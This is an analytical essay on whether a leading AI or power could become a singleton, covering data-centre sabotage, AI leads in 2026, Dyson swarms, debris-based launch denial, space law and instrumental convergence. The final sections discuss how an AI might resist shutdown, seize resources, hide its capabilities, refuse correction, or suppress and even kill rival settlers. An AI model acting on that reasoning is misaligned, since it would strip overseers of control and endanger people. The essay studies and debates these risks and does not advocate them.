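An economic lead might also grow without AI that improves itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs, diffusion and slow investment close the gap. In others, even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance because widespread use of AI generates data to improve it and profits to buy more hardware. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under control, and it doesn't show which kind of run the real world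 will resemble. Sytsma also finds that a follower can do far more about the gap while it is still small.

### Sabotage and pre-emption

Some followers might sabotage the leader as well as compete with it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would have good reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, whether or not it expected the rival to keep control of the AI. An uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, and a rival that kept control could dictate terms to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

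A hostile state could begin with spying, then get hackers or insiders to secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Developers could put their computers underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that major powers can already deter one another from trying to gain a monopoly.

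*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the case for an American race to superintelligence. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, as supporters of the race believe, then China and Russia have a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide such a large project, and if rivals thought they could win, the race would be too close for the United States to count on victory.

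They also say that, for a decisive military advantage, the leader's capabilities would have to jump too suddenly for others to match them or intervene, and the leader would need a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make this possible by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence far more effective. Without any of these abilities, a leader with the best AI could still lose its cities in a war.

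Sabotage works best against slow projects. Satellites can spot a huge data centre, but not a discovery that lets the computers inside it improve themselves. A government that needed two months to notice and respond would be too late if the crucial advance took three weeks, but would have many chances to interfere if it took three years. The threat of sabotage therefore makes a multipolar world more likely after a gradual takeoff, but does much less to prevent a single winner after a fast one. It also offers little protection once an unfriendly AI has copied itself to computers in many countries. Even a limited attack on a data centre could start a nuclear war, even if neither side wanted one.

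Katzke and Futerman would prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, enforced by inspections. They think each state would rather hold back than race if it could be sure the others were holding back too. If the agreement were strong enough to stop everyone in the world, the states enforcing it would have gone some way towards forming a singleton themselves.

### How close the leaders are in late 2026

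No developer has a commanding lead at the moment. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's latest model first. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out little more than a week later and took second place, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

Public rankings could hide a large lead, because companies have stronger models that they haven't released. But in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That would be an unlikely coincidence if either company were years ahead of the other.

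Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a presentation to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It is too early to say whether the prediction will come true, but Anthropic has not yet pulled far ahead of OpenAI.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the leading models. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the top open-weight model in early December. Open-weight models make the spread of AI very hard to reverse, because a developer can't recall files that thousands of people have copied.

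The United States is trying to slow diffusion down. Since 19 November it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely. Davidson thinks a leading bloc would need to make this kind of effort, though the US effort is so far on a much smaller scale.

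AI is also taking over some of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if the rest took as long as before.

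Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true if research is getting harder about as fast as AI is getting better at it. In that case, AI could be helping a lot even though the pace of progress is steady, but that steady pace would not be a sign of a coming explosion.

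A takeoff could look ordinary for years before progress sped up dramatically. On Bostrom's curve, AI speeds up progress by only an eighth, compared with people working alone, about 39 months before the crossover. A laboratory could then truthfully report no significant speed-up, yet a lead of a few months could become decisive less than five years later.

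## Whether seizing resources in space could produce a singleton

Even if several powers on Earth stay evenly matched, one of them might pull ahead later by expanding into space. A government, company or AI could send out machines, take most of the solar system's resources and leave everyone else too weak to resist it. Settling space usually seems likely, however, to increase the number of independent decision-makers.

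Davidson discusses this possibility in the second half of his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, and calls it the *Grabbing New Resources argument*. In this argument, the leader takes resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sunlight that misses Earth, without attacking anyone. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. Anyone who could collect all of the Sun's output would have over two billion times as much solar energy as Earth receives.

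Davidson is unsure whether the leader could take more than its proportional share of space resources. If a country with 60 per cent of world output could take only 60 per cent of the solar system, the balance of power would stay the same. Other countries would have good reason to insist on their share if they foresaw that the leader would otherwise dominate them. But the leader might get over 90 per cent if early arrivals had a large advantage, or if it could convince the others that it would always respect their sovereignty.

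Without a winner-takes-all effect of this kind, expansion into space could make a country's dominance permanent but could not create it. If a country took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while its technology was ahead, the other countries could later match its technology but would together have only a ninth of its resources.

### Taking Mercury apart

The usual plan for collecting the Sun's energy is a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how machines might build one from the planet Mercury.

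The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They use a tenth of the power to launch rock into space, and the rest is lost or used to process the rock. Half of the rock becomes solar collectors, each equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. These send energy back to Mercury, which lets the machines launch more rock. Turning rock into a working collector takes five years.

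The swarm's average doubling time is much shorter than the five-year delay. On these assumptions, a square kilometre of collectors in full sunlight can launch enough material in five years to build nearly 700 more square kilometres. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that growing from one square kilometre to a complete swarm, about 55 doublings, would take 31 years and 85 days, or an average of seven months per doubling. Mercury would still look almost untouched after 20 years, and most of its mass would be removed in the last four years.

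Armstrong and Sandberg want to show what known physics allows, and they assume that machines can do all the work without people. Even so, the last part of their timetable is doubtful because Mercury would overheat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin if the Sun's whole output turned to heat there, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000. The machines would reach that limit after about two decades and could then work only as fast as the planet could shed heat. Removing the whole planet would take about 50 years at 4,000 kelvin and about 850 years at 2,000, roughly where the rock melts.

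Overheating is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete swarm, but less of one for someone who only wants to outgrow everyone else. By the time a swarm had heated Mercury to 4,000 kelvin, the swarm would already be supplying over 6,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The builders could also mine asteroids, which shed heat more easily because they are spread out. The asteroid belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, so it would make less than 1 per cent of a swarm unless the collectors were thinner. Even a swarm that small could catch over ten million times as much sunlight as Earth does.

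A finished swarm could power launches to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams, including its AI. Fixed launchers would fire it from the solar system, and it would carry a rocket only to slow down on arrival. The type of rocket determines how fast it can travel.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time the swarm needs to power all the launches |
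|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

These times depend heavily on the machine's small size. With a 500-tonne machine, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's output. Armstrong and Sandberg also admit that if space contained ten times as many large dust grains as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group.

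They suggest that a dominant group might send probes everywhere, even if it had no use for other galaxies, because dissidents could otherwise flee too fast to be caught. The surest way to prevent that is to get there first. The group's "police probes" could wait quietly for centuries and act only if somebody broke the rules. Most probes would fly straight to their destinations, with one or two stops at most, so their programming would have few chances to change on the way.

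### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Jordan Stone, who fears that independent settlements would eventually destroy one another, has also described three stages at which someone could take control of the long-term future. The first is a contest for Earth, which someone would probably win by using AI or self-copying machines. If nobody wins, the second contest is for the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that, the third is for the rest of the galaxy.

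Stone thinks the future is about 70 per cent likely to be decided on Earth and 30 per cent likely to be decided around the Sun, with almost no chance of one power winning the last stage, the race to other stars. Several powers that each controlled part of a Dyson swarm could all launch fast probes, and none could easily reach every star first. A power that skipped the Sun and went straight to Alpha Centauri would do badly because its ship, without a swarm to propel it, might take around a century to arrive. In that time, a rival that stayed behind could build a swarm, launch faster ships and perhaps block the lasers pushing the first one.

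The second stage favours whoever starts first. Stone estimates that a swarm would grow about 80-fold in its first four years and 150-fold in five. If a company spent $500 million to start one and a competitor noticed four years later, the competitor would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, assuming it could build and launch that much equipment.

This gives a possible answer to Davidson's question about the country with 60 per cent of world output. Growing 80-fold in four years means roughly tripling every year. Suppose two countries together produce all the world's output, spend the same share of it on swarms, and expand at this rate without interfering with each other until all the sunlight is taken.

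| Head start | Final share for a country with 60% of output | Final share for a country with 40% of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| 1 year | 82% | 67% |
| 2 years | 93% | 86% |
| 4 years | 99% | 98% |

In this simple model, a country gets no extra advantage from being larger, but a head start matters a great deal. The larger country would need to start about 20 months early to take more than 90 per cent, and even the smaller one could do it with a lead of just under two and a half years. On Earth, a follower can catch up when the leader's growth slows, but here the leader slows because no sunlight is left, so the follower has no room to grow.

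The leader could even take sunlight from a rival that already had a swarm of collectors by building its own closer to the Sun and shading the rival's. The rival could respond by moving closer still, and the two could keep moving inward until one side's collectors overheated. Stone therefore doubts that several owners could share the Sun stably.

Stone overstates one figure, though the error doesn't change the argument much. Stone says that a thousandth of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. That is about right for a complete swarm, if its collectors turn a third of the light into useful power and the comparison is with the sunlight that reaches Earth. A thousandth of a swarm would supply about 750,000 times the power of that sunlight, which is still about 7 billion times the roughly 18 terawatts (trillion watts) that people use today. On Armstrong and Sandberg's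 timetable, a swarm that was a thousandth built would be finished in less than six years.

To become a singleton, the owner of a swarm would have to turn its energy into control over everyone else. Stone suggests lasers and missiles but admits it is unclear exactly how this would work. The owner might also need to defend the swarm indefinitely. Even as the owner of a swarm run by a human-level AI, Stone would worry about a superintelligence on Earth.

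### Would anyone get a head start?

Readers of Stone's argument accepted that a year's lead in building a swarm might be decisive, but one of them thought nobody would get that lead. This reader argued that any power able to build self-copying industry in space would know that waiting a year would be disastrous. With growth this fast, waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

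Stone replied that a rival might have other priorities, such as surviving on Earth, or might be unwilling to make a huge investment that would pay off only later. An asteroid-mining company might also already have the equipment. In one of Stone's scenarios, one or two such companies dominate the industry, start making solar panels to power their own mines, and end up five years ahead of everyone else. This seems more plausible than a sudden dash for the Sun, because each step would be profitable on its own and might not look like an attempt to take over.

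Davidson raised a different objection in the comments, that growth on Earth could go far enough to give somebody a decisive advantage before space mattered. According to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), growth would have to move into space once people had used up Earth's fuels and were using all the sunlight that reaches the planet. That sunlight amounts to over 9,000 times the power people now use. In Davidson's model of ever-faster growth, a country that starts with 60 per cent of world output reaches 99 per cent by the time world output has risen about 120-fold. If energy use rose in step with output, the country would have a decisive advantage long before growth had to move into space.

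But that result assumes the leader doesn't trade with others or let them copy its technology. If inventions spread quickly, several powers could still be competing when they reached the limits of Earth, and Stone's second stage would matter a great deal. Stone's 30 per cent is a personal guess, but a figure close to zero would be hard to justify.

Secrecy could give somebody a head start, though probably not a long one. Stone suggests that a builder could pretend to be mining asteroids, work on the far side of the Sun, or turn its thin collectors edge-on so that telescopes on Earth couldn't see them, but gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and not for long. A commenter objected that the necessary technology is as far from today's as a car-battery factory is from a medieval blacksmith's forge, and that nobody could hide a research programme larger than Apollo. Collectors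 also give off heat as infrared light. When Freeman Dyson proposed the idea of such swarms in 1960, he suggested looking for alien ones by their infrared light.

It might not matter much if everyone could see the swarm growing, because other governments would still have to recognise what it could become, agree on a response and build rockets. If that took two years, the first builder would be nine times ahead by the time they started.

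### Shutting others out of space

A first mover could extend its lead by stopping anyone else from leaving Earth. Fin Moorhouse investigated one way to do this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). The first mover would send self-sufficient machines to the Moon or beyond, then fill the orbits near Earth with so much debris that nobody could follow.

In Moorhouse's model, the expected number of fatal collisions for a rocket is

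*E* = *nσvT*

where *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, *σ* is the rocket's cross-sectional area, *v* is the speed of the fragments relative to it, and *T* is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e⁻ᴱ. A rocket crosses the most crowded orbits in about eight minutes, so at present it should expect only one fatal collision in two million launches.

An accident is unlikely to close off space. *Kessler syndrome*, a chain reaction in which satellites collide and their fragments cause more collisions, could make satellites very expensive to operate. But even on pessimistic assumptions, Moorhouse estimates that *E* would rise only to 0.25, so about 78 per cent of rockets would still get through.

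Deliberately releasing millimetre-sized pellets would be much worse. If *E* were 10, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of getting one rocket through. By the formula, this would require about 59,000 tons of pellets. Moorhouse gives 6,000 because of an error in converting kilograms to tons. Launching the pellets would cost nearly $60 billion at roughly $1,000 a kilogram, and would take almost 30 years at the rate the world launched payloads in 2024.

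Moorhouse thinks the plan would probably fail, and the correction makes failure more likely. Rockets could carry a thin outer sheet to shatter each pellet and spread the impact over the wall behind it. To stop a two-gram fragment travelling at 10 kilometres a second, that wall would need to be about 0.66 centimetres of aluminium, slightly thicker than the fuel tanks on existing rockets. If shields stopped 99 of every 100 otherwise fatal hits, *E* would fall from 10 to 0.1 and nine rockets in ten would get through.

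Other countries would also have time to react. They could bomb the launch sites, which are hard to hide, or send up their own machines before the debris became too thick. An attacker strong enough to hold off the rest of the world meanwhile could just as well conquer Earth directly. Launching from the Moon would be safer, but loose sand thrown from there would not settle into a low orbit around Earth. The attacker would need steerable vehicles to carry it, and these would take months to get into position if they slowed down by repeatedly skimming the atmosphere.

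Moorhouse thinks that sabotaging launch sites or shooting down rockets might shut others out of space much more effectively than debris, but did not examine these methods. *Could space debris block access to outer space* points out that armed forces already study how to stop nuclear missiles just after launch. Fox (2026), in *An Opportunity of Global Significance for the US Space Force*, quotes a military definition of "space control" that includes denying an adversary the freedom to operate in space.

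However, Moorhouse thinks a first mover could take most of the resources without blocking anyone, by growing faster. Keeping the route to space open would therefore not guarantee that anything worth having was left for others.

### What space law forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets all states explore and use space. Article II forbids countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, using or occupying it, or any other means. The treaty also requires states to supervise their companies in space. So no government may declare that it owns Mercury, or authorise a company to claim it on the country's behalf.

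But the treaty doesn't specify who owns extracted material. An American law of 2015 lets US citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids, without claiming the asteroids themselves for the United States. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The American-led Artemis Accords, which are not legally binding, take the same view. Critics reply that mining for profit is appropriation "by means of use". The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for international management of such resources, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

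A country can also keep others out of a place without owning it. *Return to the Moon* (2026) explains that states keep jurisdiction over their equipment and can require advance notice before anyone visits their stations. Others must consult them before doing anything that might seriously interfere with their work. These powers could matter on the Moon, which typically has fewer than ten of each kind of especially useful site, each a few kilometres across. Mackey, in *Regulation Without Appropriation*, warns that the first to arrive could lock everyone else out permanently, and proposes designated areas that would help operators avoid one another without counting as territorial claims.

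No rule limits how much sunlight anyone may collect. Stone points out that every step in building a Dyson swarm has a legal precedent, since spacecraft already run on solar power and Japan and the United States have kept samples from asteroids. But those samples weighed grams, whereas a company that took Mercury apart and owned every rock it removed would eventually own the whole planet. Nobody has tested whether the treaty would allow that.

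*How to make the future better* suggests agreeing on limits now, while few governments expect to need them. One option is a rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's. Governments would have to settle the details beforehand, because an industry that tripled every year would grow from 1 per cent of Earth's present economy to 100 per cent in just over four years. They would also need to be able to enforce the rule from the start, because once one swarm had outgrown everyone else, the rule would apply only if the swarm's owner agreed to it.

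## Whether the leading AI would want to suppress rivals

An AI that had become more powerful than everyone else could choose whether to let rivals exist. The argument that the first advanced AI would settle the outcome everywhere assumes, as its second premise, that this AI would have reason to stop its rivals whether it was friendly or unfriendly. The main support for this premise is a general argument about goals, but several philosophers have recently questioned how much that argument can predict.

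### Why almost any goal supplies a reason

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that AIs with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the example of a robot that only wants to win as many games of chess as possible. It can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it has reason to stop anyone who keeps trying. More computing power would help it win more games, so it has reason to break into other people's computers. Since most resources are in space, and the first to reach a region can keep others out, even a chess robot has reason to get there first.

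Some intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts part of this into mathematics. It divides the universe into regions and proves that an AI will interfere in a region it doesn't care about if doing so recovers the resources it uses and yields resources that improve the outcome elsewhere. The AI may interfere even if it cares slightly about the region. In the paper's simplest example, each region is a row of ones and zeros, and the AI wants ones. It can burn any digit for a unit of energy, then use that energy to turn a zero into a one somewhere else. If a one on Earth is worth 5 to the AI and a one on Mars is worth 1, it will burn a one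 on Mars to make a one on Earth, for a net gain of 4.

The model covers resources much better than rivals. It includes other agents only by assuming that the AI can already predict how they will react. A simpler comparison captures the motive for suppressing a rival. Let *r* be the chance that a settlement will one day build an AI that gets in the leader's way, *L* the share of its goals the leader would then lose, and *c* the cost of preventing this, as a share of everything the leader could achieve. The leader gains by acting if

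*rL* > *c*

If *r* is 1 per cent and *L* is a half, prevention is worth up to 0.5 per cent of everything the leader could achieve. For an AI that commanded most of the Sun's output, prevention might take up closer to a millionth of that total, making the benefit up to 5,000 times larger than what the AI gave up. So even an AI that cares only about a single object on Earth could have reason to watch every other planet.

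The same comparison applies to a friendly AI. An unfriendly rival could harm the people the friendly AI cares about, so *L* might be even larger. But a friendly AI would also count the settlers' lost freedom as part of *c*, so it would look for the gentlest method that worked.

### Suppression without killing

A leading AI could become a singleton without killing anyone. It could take away a settlement's most powerful computers, monitor its research, or absorb its people and machines into a larger political system. For example, a Martian city might run its own schools and elections but be permanently banned from building advanced AI. The city would still be part of a singleton if its settlers could not evade the ban or otherwise challenge the authority behind it.

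An AI that didn't care about the settlers would choose whichever method took the fewest resources. Killing them might take fewer than watching them forever, and it would free their land and materials. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land on Earth receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that living things hold about a hundred million joules more per square metre. Mars gets less than half as much sunlight and has no forests to burn. An AI that wanted energy would therefore have less reason to strip Mars than Earth, but a city that could build a rival AI would be just as threatening on either planet.

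### From having a reason to acting on it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a goal can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by every available means. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He says that to show AI threatens humanity's existence, one must show that many AIs would seek power to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical ones establish this.

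The informal argument is that developers will accidentally give AIs the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that small errors are likely but doubts that they will grow into a willingness to sacrifice humanity. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that modern AIs need not interpret instructions absurdly literally, but weaker evidence about what an AI would do with real power, since a model can give the right answer in a conversation and act differently in a long task.

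Thorstad targets one of the mathematical arguments, a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider the ways of assigning rewards to the situations an AI might reach, and find that most favour moves that keep more options open. An AI that has been shut down has no options left, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the AI can count sheep but can't leave. By the same reasoning, most assignments would send the AI into Dreamland. If a clever AI would see that all those states are much alike, counting options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

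In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping its present desires, but he does not think the same holds for seeking power. He also suggests that disempowering people could reduce an AI's options, because it might have fewer agents to interact with. One reply is that his models leave out the most relevant kind of choice, in which an agent acts now to put itself in a better position later.

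In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if that option allows everything the other does and more. But most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and then which option the agent prefers depends on what it wants. An agent that likes nearly every outcome will mostly want the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that dislikes nearly every outcome will want the power to bring about the few it likes.

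Tarsney argues that this uncertainty matters much less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent's goals are, unless the present situation is already very good or seeking that power would require large sacrifices. In a multipolar world, where no agent can hope for that much power, we may be able to infer little from instrumental convergence. The first two premises are therefore closely linked, since an AI that has pulled decisively ahead is the kind most likely to want to stay ahead.

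Thorstad's objection is also weaker against the second premise than against the claim he discusses, because a leading AI could suppress its rivals without doing anything like robbing a bank. Someone who would never steal might still lock their door and vote for laws against private nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI with ordinary moral scruples might be willing to stop a settlement from building a dangerous AI.

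Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza would each go along with anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza without disempowering the others. Settlers would pose no threat to the leading AI if they always deferred to it, but they could become a serious obstacle if they wanted an AI of their own.

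### An AI that ignores space

In an online discussion of Elon Musk's proposed Mars colony, one participant argued that the colony would slightly reduce the danger from an unfriendly AI. Some unfriendly AIs would care only about Earth, the participant reasoned, so fewer would threaten both planets than would threaten Earth.

Another participant replied that the same logic would favour dressing in green, which is much cheaper than going to Mars, because fewer AIs would kill people in green than would kill people in general. For practical purposes, though, the two groups of AIs are the same. Someone else described the promised "somewhat" as "epsilon", the mathematical term for a quantity as small as you like.

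The reply listed reasons why an AI might leave Mars alone. A war on Earth might destroy its rockets, or attacking the colony might not be worth it. Its programmers might have given it a preference for tools that can't fly in space, for example if they built it to make cars. Or it might care too little about the future to bother with Mars. The critic accepted that these reasons made sense.

The critic was right about arbitrary limits. If nothing explains why an AI would ignore Mars, it is no more likely to do so than to spare people who wear green. A preference for certain tools is only a slightly better explanation, because an AI that can't use rockets could pay someone else to use them or trick someone into doing so. However, high costs or short planning horizons could explain why an AI would ignore Mars.

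Short horizons are quite plausible, because many training methods reward an AI less for results that come later. Suppose an AI values each year's results at a tenth of the previous year's, and a colony on Mars is 30 years from building a rival. The AI would value the loss from that rival at 10⁻³⁰ of its full size, and would ignore the colony. But this would only postpone the problem. When the colony was six months from finishing the rival, the AI would value the loss at about a third of its full size, and on the earlier figures preventing it would be well worthwhile. The AI could still sabotage the colony's computers by radio.

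A settlement at Proxima Centauri would be much safer. Machines travelling at half the speed of light would take eight and a half years to arrive, so the AI would have to act when it still discounted the loss to about three billionths of its full size. A steep enough discount could therefore protect a settlement around another star, even if the settlement was building its own AI.

But such an impatient AI might never lead in space. A swarm of solar collectors that tripled in size every year would be a poor investment for an AI that cared only a tenth as much about each year as about the year before. The most patient AIs would have the strongest reasons both to expand and to worry about distant settlements.

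### Goals that are easy to satisfy

An AI might also leave others alone because it already had nearly everything it wanted. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might lose a war has less motive to start one than an overwhelmingly powerful AI, because the weaker AI has to weigh fighting against what it could get by cooperating.

Suppose an AI can achieve 99.9 per cent of its goal in peace, all of it by defeating a settlement, and none of it if it attacks and loses. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 99.9 per cent. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the settlement will build an AI that ruins everything. The first AI can then expect to achieve only 0.95 × 99.9, or about 94.9 per cent, of its goal in peace, so it should attack if it has a 95 per cent chance of winning.

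A leader's modest goals therefore protect settlers best when the settlers are harmless and the leader is unsure it would win. A leader that was almost certain to win might act even against a small threat, since even an AI that only wanted to preserve one museum would have reason to prevent anyone from becoming able to demolish it. An AI would not have this reason if its goal was complete and needed no further protection, but most useful tasks are not like that.

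*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that an AI with limited goals may need few resources to satisfy people who only want to live comfortably, but that people who also want to be able to correct the AI need it to care about them enough to accept correction. By the same reasoning, an AI might let settlers keep their farms but refuse to let them build a machine that could overrule it.

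### Bargains and mergers

War is wasteful, so two intelligent rivals should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of such bargaining from political science. Suppose a leading AI and a space settlement are contesting resources worth 100. The AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 70 to the AI (80 − 10) and 10 to the settlement (20 − 10). Any division that gives the AI between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

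The deal can fail if the settlement is building its own AI. Suppose that AI would raise the settlement's chance of winning to 70 per cent. War would then be worth 60 to the settlement, so it could insist on at least 60 and leave the leader with no more than 40. A leader that foresaw this would prefer to fight now, for an expected 70, unless the settlement could bind itself not to use its future strength.

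Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions the theory that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power helped cause the First World War. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that the same problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state nears building superintelligence. A remote settlement would be in a similar position to that state, and its promises would be harder to check.

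Secrecy makes matters worse. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, both friendly and unfriendly AIs have reason to hide their abilities. A settlement would have the same reason to hide its AI from a leader that might attack. The leader could not easily tell whether settlers had given up their project or continued it in secret. Permanent inspections would solve this, but if the settlement could not refuse them, they would bring the leader much closer to being a singleton.

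Greater intelligence would not guarantee a deal either. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that bargaining is a distinct skill, and that intelligent agents can still fail to agree if they have different ideas of fairness or have committed to incompatible demands. Being able to make binding promises helps agents trust one another, but it also lets each side try to force the other to give way by committing first.

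Two AIs might avoid these difficulties by merging their goals. If one wanted to build telescopes and the other wanted to plant forests, both could adopt a goal that included both aims, weighted by each AI's bargaining strength. Neither would later want to cheat, because they would want the same things. Omohundro suggests that even a defeated AI would rather accept new goals that kept some of its old ones than be destroyed. Each AI would need to verify that the other had changed its goals, which might be possible with software but is hard to imagine with humans.

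A merger would avoid a war but still produce a singleton, since two AIs that permanently shared one goal and acted on it together would be a single agent. It could still greatly change the value of the future. If a friendly AI merged with an unfriendly one, people might keep a tenth of the universe instead of none. The number of settlements could then matter, because a settlement that had built a friendly AI would have something to bargain with.

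All these bargains depend on the two sides being fairly close in strength. Goldstein says his model does not apply to people who step on ant-hills. If the leader were almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, the settlement would accept nearly any terms, and the leader would have little reason to offer good ones.

Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from their property, relying on a law that all parties, including AIs, accept. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law once people no longer have any power. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about people.

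### The threat of retaliation

A leader that would lose too much by attacking might tolerate a rival. As in the Cold War, the settlement would have to be able to hit back after a surprise attack, but the leader would try to make itself hard to hurt. Omohundro expects AIs to store copies of themselves in many places, so that losing one would matter little.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them will leave them a given share of resources only if they could destroy a larger share of what it produces. If the AI learned to produce a thousand times as much from the same materials, while the damage settlers could do stayed fixed, it would gain a thousand times as much from taking their land without risking a greater loss.

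A settlement with its own AI could also keep improving its weapons, so deterrence between it and the leader might last. The dangerous time would come earlier, when the settlement was close to having an advanced AI but could not yet hit back. The leader would then have strong reason to strike or demand inspections. Deterrence is therefore a more convincing exception for a rival that is already strong than for one about to become strong.

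### An AI that values other agents

An AI built to want others to exist might still suppress its rivals, depending on exactly what it wants. If its goal were to have as many distinct minds as possible, it might destroy every powerful rival and fill the universe with small, slightly different minds that could never threaten it. To tolerate rivals, it would have to value the independence of others, including their freedom to build machines that might one day oppose it.

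Tarsney considers AIs that dislike seeking power. He says that if we knew nothing about an AI's goals, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. But developers don't choose goals at random, and they could deliberately train an AI to respect other people's decisions. That may make this the most promising of the exceptions.

Respect for everybody's autonomy is hard to extend to a settlement that is building its own AI. A friendly leading AI would also have to consider the settlement's neighbours, who might all die if the new AI was unfriendly. Liberal governments let citizens do many foolish things but do not let them make nerve gas at home. A friendly AI would probably set a similar limit, unless defence was so much easier than attack that one unfriendly AI could not do much harm.

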